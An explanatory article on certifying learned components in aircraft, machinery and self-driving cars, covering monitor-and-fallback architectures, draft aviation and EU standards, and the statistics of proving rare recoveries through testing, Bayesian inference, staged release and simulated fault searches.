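The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of short loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Processing a single camera image executes almost all of it, so engineers can reach full statement coverage with one test without learning how the network responds to a wet runway. The network's behaviour depends on the values of the weights, which coverage analysis doesn't examine. Counting patterns of activity inside the network doesn't solve the problem, because a network of 100 units that each either pass on a signal or block it could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test.

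SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) identifies traceability as a gap in current certification, because a machine produces the detailed design and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs. For example, an engineer can require a network to locate the centre line of a taxiway to within a metre, but can't write a requirement for an individual weight.

Engineers can still test a neural network against requirements, but each test shows less than it would for ordinary code. In ordinary code, inputs that take the same path usually get the same treatment, so one test can stand for many. Two images of the same road, one with a few painted lines added, also take the same path through a network's code, but they can produce very different steering commands.

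EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute, which shifts the effort to checking the data and the training process. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on "unseen operational data". A network could perform adequately on new examples from familiar conditions and still fail in unforeseen ones.

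### Bounding the network with ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 avoids these difficulties by treating the network as a "complex function" that may do anything. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the method to aircraft systems in general. It is a form of the Simplex design, and the parts around the network are

- an input manager, which checks the data that the protective parts rely on;
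- a safety monitor, which compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits;
- a switch;
- one or more recovery functions, such as landing or returning to a safe area.

These parts need a level of assurance that matches the harm a failure could do. If they are conventional software, engineers can approve them under DO-178C in the usual way. The network needs much less evidence, which is commercially attractive. Cofer says the goal is to persuade the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to accept the monitor and the architecture so that a company can later change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

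The standard leaves the applicant to decide which hazards to monitor, where to set the limits and which recovery functions will work, and then to convince the regulator. If the applicant overlooks a hazard, nothing monitors it. The applicant also has to justify the interval between checks. In Slagel and colleagues' example of two approaching drones, the proof holds only if this interval is shorter than the time the drone needs to move out of the way, for example 2 seconds.

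### A taxiing aircraft

Cofer's team built a demonstration based on the 2017 edition. A network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate. Three monitors calculated the same distance by conventional methods.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings | Normally |
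| Computer vision | Finds the line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings | When neither of the others is available |

The order reflects how errors grow. An error of 0.05 m/s in the sideways velocity reading makes the GPS monitor's position drift by 3 m in a minute, so the computer-vision monitor resets it. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the acceleration moves the inertial estimate by 18 m in the same time.

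A program called the contingency manager used the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then ordered it to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its output helped determine when to resume after slowing or stopping. The team used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the program that selects a monitor, both with proofs of correctness.

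The team deliberately tested the monitors with badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another had learned only from afternoon images and steered it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. These demonstrations do not establish a success rate, but the monitors worked without having to recognise unfamiliar light.

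Changing the time of day did not affect the GPS, the inertial sensors or the brakes. But ice on the taxiway could make the contingency manager's stored braking profiles wrong, and glare might cause errors in both the network and the computer-vision monitor at the same time.

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because older methods can measure the distance from a line. The team's next problem was avoiding other aircraft, where the safety goal already depended on assumptions about how those aircraft behave. The team also planned to work on decisions to abandon a landing or take-off, when the aircraft cannot always stop.

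### Draft standards for the learned part

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for the network itself, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers can't reliably apply the existing standards. The committee hopes authorities will accept the new standard as a means of compliance, but has repeatedly missed its target dates. In August 2025, it was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December.

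The 2025 draft sets requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, but only up to level C. On an airliner, that excludes any function whose failure could by itself destroy the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. A monitor might make the limit less restrictive. For a catastrophic failure, ARP4754, SAE's guidance on developing aircraft systems, allows one part to be as low as level C if an independent part at level A guards against the same failure. In principle, a learned steering function at level C could work alongside a monitor and backup at level A.

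The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop changing before use, so it would exclude the network that adjusted its weights aboard NASA's F-15. It also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), even when training ends before the first flight. Many of the learned recovery controllers for robots are trained this way. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a study of the gaps for June 2027.

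EASA's rules are not final either. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is to adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

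A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June is more relevant to aircraft that have to recover without a pilot's help. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent. Its guidance is for exploring these uses and isn't binding. The earlier issue, from March 2024, covered only models that are fixed before approval. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove that limit, since this training can also finish before approval.

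EASA expects evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA also asks for a check that inputs are within the limits for which the applicant has established performance, and for a warning to users when they are not.

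A check that conditions are within the operating domain depends on how the applicant describes that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for writing the description. When tested on a collision-avoidance network, the method produced a more detailed description than earlier work on the same use. More detail helps engineers find gaps in their data. But if they describe a taxiway only by visibility, time of day and surface, the check will not detect misleading paint on a clear afternoon, because those conditions are within every boundary.

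### Failure targets for machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
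| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 200, which is within the SIL 2 range. On average, the plant has an accident once every 2,000 years. But this calculation assumes that whatever raises the pressure does not also affect the shutdown system. If one pressure rise in ten came from an unforeseen condition that also disabled the shutdown system, the system would fail about 10.5% of the time. The plant would then have an accident about once every 96 years, and the shutdown system would not meet even SIL 1.

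Engineers calculate these probabilities from random hardware failures, such as worn relays. A design mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions arise, so the standard addresses design mistakes by prescribing development techniques for each level. A network's error on an unfamiliar image resembles a design mistake. At SIL 2 and above, the second edition, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults and against systems that reconfigure themselves during operation. It therefore discourages learned or adaptive recovery in the more critical safety functions, but offers no method for verifying a network.

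ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. The report separately considers how a machine uses the AI. A network that decides when to stop a press is part of the safety function, but one that only plans the press's movements is not, even if it makes the light curtain stop the press more often.

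The report discusses using conventional supervisors to keep an AI system within safe limits, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to provide them. Manufacturers of machine controls also use ISO 13849-1, which ISO (2023) says applies regardless of the technology used.

### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. Under its safety requirements, a fault or an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in advance. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

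Under the regulation, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* explains that self-evolving behaviour and the use of machine learning for safety functions are the two properties that identify AI products that need certification by an outside body. It is less clear how this applies to a network that stops learning before sale, because it uses machine learning but no longer evolves.

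Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a backup or set a maximum failure rate. It allows systems to keep learning after sale if developers limit the risk of biased outputs affecting later inputs.

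A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

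Machinery makers will work for up to 18 months under the new Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements before the AI-specific ones apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available either. Aviation keeps its own approval system, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out how the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's NPA 2025-07 responds to those requirements.

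### Where each approach puts the evidence

| Document | Backup | Learned part | Conditions nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Full verification if it is conventional software | No workable method | Only where a broad requirement covers them |
| ASTM F3269 | High assurance | Left unverified | Those that make the network misbehave but leave the monitor and backup working |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Mainly a matter for existing standards | Checks on data, training and performance | Limits the possible harm by excluding the most critical functions |
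| EASA proposals | Human override and recovery | Evidence within a declared domain | Monitoring after deployment |
| IEC 61508 with TR 5469 | Failure targets and prescribed techniques | Extra methods, where engineers can identify them | Supervisors that limit behaviour |
| Machinery Regulation | Ability to stop and correct the machine | Outside certification for some products | Limits on task and movement space |
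| AI Act, Article 15 | Optional | General duty of resilience | The same general duty, with no set test |

The documents that offer the most protection in unforeseen conditions limit what the machine may do, whatever the cause. Restricting a factory robot to a fixed space protects people outside that space even if nobody can explain why the robot swung the wrong way, but it does not protect a technician working inside. For a mobile robot that shares a floor with people, the safe space changes from moment to moment, so the monitor has to track where the people are.

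If only a trained network can reliably locate the people the monitor must protect, the monitor needs a learned component. Aviation has the same problem with people on a taxiway, whom GPS and inertial sensors cannot detect. If hitting them counted as a catastrophic failure for the aircraft, the monitor would normally need assurance level A, but the draft standard covers learned components only up to level C.

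## How much testing can prove about rare recoveries

When nobody can prove that a network will work, engineers can still run it for a long time and count its failures, whatever their causes. But demonstrating a low failure rate takes a very long test, and demonstrating recovery from rare conditions takes even longer.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, engineers can rule out any *p* that would have made such a run unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, they solve

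(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the largest failure probability that testers cannot rule out after *n* passes and no failures is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 passes and no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The 95% describes the test, because a machine that failed more often than claimed would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

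The same rule applies to hours or miles. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the strictest end of the machinery targets, engineers need three billion hours of testing without a failure. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure is a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. One copy that just met this limit would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and they noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

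### Test miles and the fatality rate

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the bound to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

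The company needs far more test miles once deaths occur and it wants to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the company would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million each quarter, which would bring the total to roughly 350 million by late November. Kalra and Paddock had called such distances impossible to drive before release, and Waymo covered them after release, while carrying passengers.

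However, the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's miles were not. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. This death counts even if the Waymo car was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone.

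Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. This is why comparisons of Waymo with human drivers can support firm conclusions about injuries but not about deaths.

### Why recoveries take longer to test

Test driving provides evidence about recovery only when the car meets an unforeseen condition. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once per million miles, since nobody knows the true rate. To show with 95% confidence that the car recovers at least 99% of the time, engineers would need 299 recoveries in a row, which would take about 299 million miles.

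| Recovery rate to show | Recoveries needed in a row | Average distance | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29 million miles | Under two months |
| 99% | 299 | 299 million miles | 1.5 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3 billion miles | 15 years |

A good car can easily fail this test. One that recovers 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of recovering 299 times in a row. If engineers allow one failure, they need 473 encounters instead of 299.

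Analysts also have to know when a car has encountered an unfamiliar hazard, which it may pass without harm and without anyone recording it. If the fallback brakes and no collision follows, it may have prevented one or reacted to a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts have to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the intervention. The reconstruction relies on a model of the car and the other road users, and that model may be least accurate in an unforeseen condition.

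Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing to very low failure rates is practical. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, their million-year test would take 16 days. Recovery from foreseen conditions is similar, because the car seldom needs it and engineers can stage hundreds of skids or sensor failures in a few days. But engineers can't stage conditions they haven't thought of, so they have to wait for those to occur.

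### Multiplying a rate by a chance

Engineers can estimate the danger from unforeseen conditions by multiplying how often such conditions arise by the chance that the car fails to cope:

Risk = λ × [*m* + (1 − *m*)·*f*]

Here λ is the rate of dangerous unforeseen conditions, *m* is the chance that the monitor misses one, and *f* is the chance that recovery fails after the monitor detects one. Suppose λ is one per million miles, *m* is 10% and *f* is 2%. The expression in brackets is then 11.8%, so the car fails to recover about once every 8.5 million miles.

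The formula assumes that the fallback would work as well in the conditions the monitor now misses as in those it catches. On that assumption, a better monitor would help most. Cutting *m* to 1% would reduce the expression in brackets to about 3%, and failures would be 34 million miles apart. But suppose the extra 9% of conditions that the new monitor catches all involve black ice, which is hard to see and also makes braking ineffective, so the fallback fails every time. The total would still be 11.8% (1% missed, 1.8% from the earlier fallback failures and 9% from ice), because detection and recovery had been failing in the same conditions.

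A second monitor can give engineers false confidence. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous conditions will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same conditions.

Butler and Finelli examined this problem in software that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote. If each program gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If independence can't be assumed, the system's chance of failing within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

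Testing cannot easily show whether two programs fail independently. Suppose a single program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and joint errors were far more common than independence would predict.

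### Estimating what nobody has seen

λ is the hardest quantity in the risk formula to measure, because many unforeseen conditions have not happened yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, partly solves this problem. Suppose a company's records contain 10,000 unusual encounters, sorted into kinds such as "loose animal" or "fallen load", and 40 of those kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

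We can see why by removing each encounter from the records in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It is missing in exactly 40 cases, where the removed encounter was the only one of its kind. So if each encounter is treated as the latest, 0.4% of them would have been new.

If a fleet has one unusual encounter every 1,000 miles, this estimate implies a new kind of encounter every 250,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 16 new kinds a week.

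Some new kinds of encounter might be harmless and others deadly, but the estimate doesn't show how many there are of each, because it counts a parade float and an open trench equally, as one new kind each. The result also depends on how people sort the encounters. If all tow trucks belong to one kind, the crookedly towed pickup in Phoenix was not new, but an analyst who recorded the angle of each tow would have counted it as new. The records also omit hazards that nobody noticed.

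The number of kinds of surprise seen only once also shows whether fixing each problem as it appears can work. Koopman argues that it may not, because surprises on the road may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of them come from a huge number of extremely rare kinds. Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first fleet's surprises come from 50 kinds, each occurring once every 50 million miles. The second fleet's come from 500,000 kinds, each occurring once every 500 billion miles.

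After 500 million miles, both fleets have met about 500 surprises. The first has met each of its 50 kinds about ten times, and if its engineers have corrected the software for all of them, it will meet no more. The second has met almost 500 different kinds, nearly all of them once. Its engineers have made about ten times as many corrections but have removed only 0.1% of the danger. A real fleet probably faces a mixture of common surprises that engineers can soon eliminate and many rare ones that they cannot.

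Waymo argues that its cars drive so much that they regularly meet many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A long record is good evidence about those situations. But if the distribution of situations has a heavy tail, the next surprise will probably be one the fleet has never met, and the car will need a general way of staying safe instead of a specific correction.

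An improving trend has the same weakness. In software data that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's chance of failing on an input was 98% after testers had removed one error, 0.12% after five, and still 0.08% after six. Extending the trend to the reliability that a life-critical system needs, they estimated that testers would have had to remove 23 errors and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted similar models to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's software. They recommend using the models to help plan tests, and Zhao's group later argued against basing safety decisions directly on such trends.

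### Assumptions that fail in practice

The zero-failure bound assumes that the trials are independent. The San Francisco blackout tested hundreds of cars at once, but it was a single event. Suppose a company reports 299 successful recoveries from 30 incidents, each involving about ten cars. If cars in the same incident always succeed or fail together, the company has only 30 independent trials and can claim a recovery rate of at least 90.5%, not 99%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence by including a separate probability that one failure is followed by another. Assessors must then justify some belief about that probability too.

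The bound also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the test. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five areas, none of which gets appreciable snow, and the company says it has driven only limited distances on freeways. According to El Español, Waymo plans to expand to Toronto in 2028. Even a much longer record from Phoenix would provide almost no evidence about driving in a Toronto winter.

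Software updates may be the most serious difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. On a strict reading, tests from before an update no longer count. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, receives new software every four weeks and meets an unforeseen condition once per million miles. Each version meets about 16 such conditions before the next one replaces it. Even if it recovers every time, the company can claim a recovery rate of only 83%.

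Waymo combines the miles from all its versions in its safety comparison because smaller groups would have less statistical power. It notes that researchers also pool data on emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the fleet has prevented injuries so far, but a pooled average can hide one bad release, such as the 2025 update after which some cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo relies on a separate safety case and set of tests to judge whether a new version is ready.

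Some evidence may still apply after an update. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant if a separate, conventional safety system prevents most accidents and only the learned part changes. This is an argument for the Simplex design, since the fallback keeps its record when the network changes. They caution, however, that a new network makes different mistakes, so the fallback may face situations its record doesn't include.

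Salako and Muhammad cite two newer methods for using evidence from before an update to assess the new version. One assumes that the new version is an improvement, and engineers have to support that assumption with evidence other than the miles driven before the update.

Poor records can also undermine the calculation. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor whose logs count wrong decisions without separating missed dangers from false alarms. They found that even an apparently cautious use of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Logs of recovery attempts therefore need to record which step failed as well as the outcome.

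### Starting with other evidence

All these calculations are based only on evidence from the test. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini says that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right for a company that has no evidence except accident-free miles. A company normally also knows how its engineers designed the car, what they have proved about the brakes and how similar systems have performed.

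Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much such evidence could add. They began with a machine about which nobody knows anything except that it has run for some time without failing. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, a machine that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

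of running for another *s* hours without failing. After 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even, and the chance of lasting a million is about 0.1%. To expect a million good hours after a test of 1,000, engineers would have to believe almost as much before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence is worth combining with tests but cannot close a gap of this size. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

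Car makers do not need to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for every claim, and for modest targets, prior evidence can shorten a test considerably. Bayesian inference combines prior evidence with test results by giving each possible failure rate a starting probability, then updating it with the results. But assessors have to state a complete set of starting probabilities, which may include beliefs they cannot justify, and those beliefs can determine the answer when a test has few or no failures.

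Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor state one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most an engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the starting distributions that agree with this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If θ is the initial confidence and the machine has passed *n* trials without a failure, the assessor can claim that the failure probability is at most *p* with a confidence of at least

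θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula puts all the favourable belief at the goal and all the unfavourable belief just above the claimed limit, so a few successes provide little evidence for one over the other.

For the 99% recovery claim, *p* is 1%. Suppose the engineers' goal was a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Initial confidence that the car meets the 0.1% goal | Recoveries in a row for 95% confidence in the 99% claim |
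|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

With 90% initial confidence, the engineers need 83 recoveries, far fewer than the 299 the ordinary method requires. With 50%, they need more than 299, because Bayesian confidence means something different from the ordinary kind and takes the engineers' doubts into account. A failure also lowers confidence more under the Bayesian method. If one of the 83 recoveries fails, and the engineers think the true failure probability could be as low as one in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 17%. A failure would be very unlikely in a car that almost never fails, so seeing one is evidence that the car fails more often.

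The method therefore makes some tests feasible, though Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay out of reach. For unforeseen conditions, the difficulty becomes justifying the initial 90% confidence. The researchers suggest basing it on experience, such as the share of similar, carefully verified systems that later proved free of faults. Engineers may have that experience for a simple fallback such as braking, along with proofs and measurements. They have much less evidence that a learned monitor can notice conditions nobody has described. Success with known conditions does not justify 90% confidence about unknown ones, and without that justification, the 95% the formula calculates is equally unjustified.

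### Releasing a fleet in stages

If engineers cannot gather enough evidence before release, they can limit the harm the cars could do while they gather more. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise. A company might begin with a few cars in good weather, then add more cars, more streets and worse weather as it gathers evidence.

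Suppose the cars meet one dangerous unforeseen condition per million miles and fail to recover from 11.8% of them, as in the earlier example. A first stage of one million miles would have a roughly one-in-nine chance of at least one failed recovery. At 200 million miles a year, the company should expect about 24 failed recoveries annually. If the recovery system is much worse than its designers believe, the small fleet will do far less damage than the full one before they find out.

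Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which Bishop and colleagues combine staged release with conservative Bayesian inference. At each stage, the company has to support a claim only about the next stretch of driving, not about the whole life of the fleet. If that stretch passes without a failure, the company can support a claim about a longer one.

Mileage alone would not justify such rapid growth. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet with 10 million failure-free miles a 91% chance of driving another million without a failure, which may seem acceptable for one stage. But the fleet's chance of reaching a total of 100 million miles without a failure is only 10%. The company still needs good reasons for confidence before the first stage, and can then use the stages to test whether that confidence was justified.

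Small stages also produce little evidence about surprises, since a million miles would contain only one on average. Some problems do not appear until the fleet is large. Ten cars could have driven through a blackout in San Francisco without revealing that hundreds of simultaneous requests would overwhelm the remote helpers. Other problems begin when the cars enter a new kind of road, as happened when Waymo's cars started using freeways. The record from city streets is then of limited use in deciding how large the next stage should be.

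Staged release is a stronger reply than the others because nobody has to know the recovery rate in advance. It exposes the public to part of the risk to measure it, so the company or its regulator should decide before each stage which events will stop the expansion. Those events should include failed recoveries that hurt nobody, such as a car driving into a closed lane, because at this scale the company may see several of them before a serious crash.

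## Testing with invented surprises, and mathematical proof

Waiting for surprises on the road takes too long, so engineers invent some and observe how the machine handles them. These invented conditions are only stand-ins for unforeseen ones, because somebody has already thought of them. Mathematical proof can cover every case in a set without testing each one, but somebody has to describe the set.

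### What a stand-in can show

A delivery robot that recovers from 95 of 100 invented hazards may not recover from about 95% of the hazards nobody invented. People invent hazards that they can imagine and stage, so the 100 are not a random sample of everything the robot will meet. Real incidents that the developers have not seen come closer to a random sample. For example, a company could test software built on data up to 2025 against the surprises of 2026. But if most surprises are of very rare kinds, those of 2027 will mostly be different from those of 2026.

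A stand-in can also be informative because it affects the machine as the real surprise would. Ice, spilled oil and wet leaves all reduce grip, so braking tests on one are useful evidence of how a fallback would stop the car on another. The tests are much weaker evidence about the monitor, because the three surfaces look different to a camera.

Engineers often rely on worst-case tests of hardware, assuming that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption generally fails for automated driving, and reports that eight autopilots lacked the properties the assumption requires. Such a system might brake in time for a car that pulls out 20 metres ahead but hit one that pulls out 30 metres ahead.

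### Methods of searching for failures

Fault injection tests how a system responds when one of its parts fails or passes on wrong information. During a run, engineers corrupt the data sent from one part to another, such as the list of nearby objects that the vision software sends to the planner, perhaps by deleting a pedestrian for two seconds. They record whether the monitor raises an alarm, when the fallback takes over and where the car ends up. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a framework for feeding false perceptions into driving software.

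The test does not depend on why the pedestrian disappeared from the list, which could be because of smoke, glare, a passing lorry or a software error. The Cruise taxi lost track of a person it had correctly detected. But engineers still have to choose what to corrupt. With 50 signals and five ways to corrupt each, there are 250 possible single faults, about 31,000 pairs and almost 2.5 million triples, before varying the timing.

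Falsification uses an optimiser to look for conditions that make a system break a requirement. Engineers first turn the requirement into a score. If a drone must stay at least 2 metres from obstacles, the score can be its closest distance minus 2. If the drone's closest distance in a run is 5 metres, the run scores 3. If it is 1.5 metres, the run scores −0.5 and counts as a failure. The optimiser tries a few combinations of wind, speed and obstacle position in a simulator, predicts which combination will score lowest, tries that one and updates its prediction.

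In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose letting the optimiser also choose between a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, realistic one for each run. A failure shows that the drone can break the requirement, at least in the simulator, but finding none proves little because the search may have missed the conditions that cause one.

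The failure an optimiser finds may be very unlikely, such as one that needs ten violent gusts in a row. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A program learns by trial and error which disturbance to apply at each step of a simulation. It gains reward for causing a failure and loses more reward the less likely each disturbance is, typically in proportion to −log *p*, where *p* is the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a failure that needs three independent gusts with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 1,000 overall) scores better than one that needs two with a probability of 1 in 100 each (1 in 10,000).

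The method can treat the controller as a black box, which suits neural networks. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues used it to find the most likely flight paths that would end in a mid-air collision despite a prototype collision-avoidance system. However, Baheri and colleagues point out that it misses particularly sparse failures and tends to find solutions similar to earlier ones. Someone must also examine the results, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, warns that simulations quickly produce more output than engineers can realistically review.

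### Estimating a crash rate from staged danger

These searches look for trouble on purpose, so the share of runs that fail is not the failure rate to expect in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers make dangerous events more common than they are in real traffic, then give each crash a smaller weight:

P(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ P(crash | *x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ describes what happened around the car in test *i*, *p* is the probability of those events in real traffic, and *q* is their probability in the test. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 100,000, and the testers raise this to one in ten. Each test drive with a cut-in then has a weight of 1/10,000. If 1,000 test drives include 100 cut-ins, and 20 of these end in a crash, the estimate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or two crashes per million drives. Without the extra cut-ins, testers would need 500,000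 drives on average to see one crash.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to automated cars. The team modelled the surrounding traffic on recorded human driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move. Almost all driving is uneventful, and a network that learned from every moment made no progress. So the team trained it only on the critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

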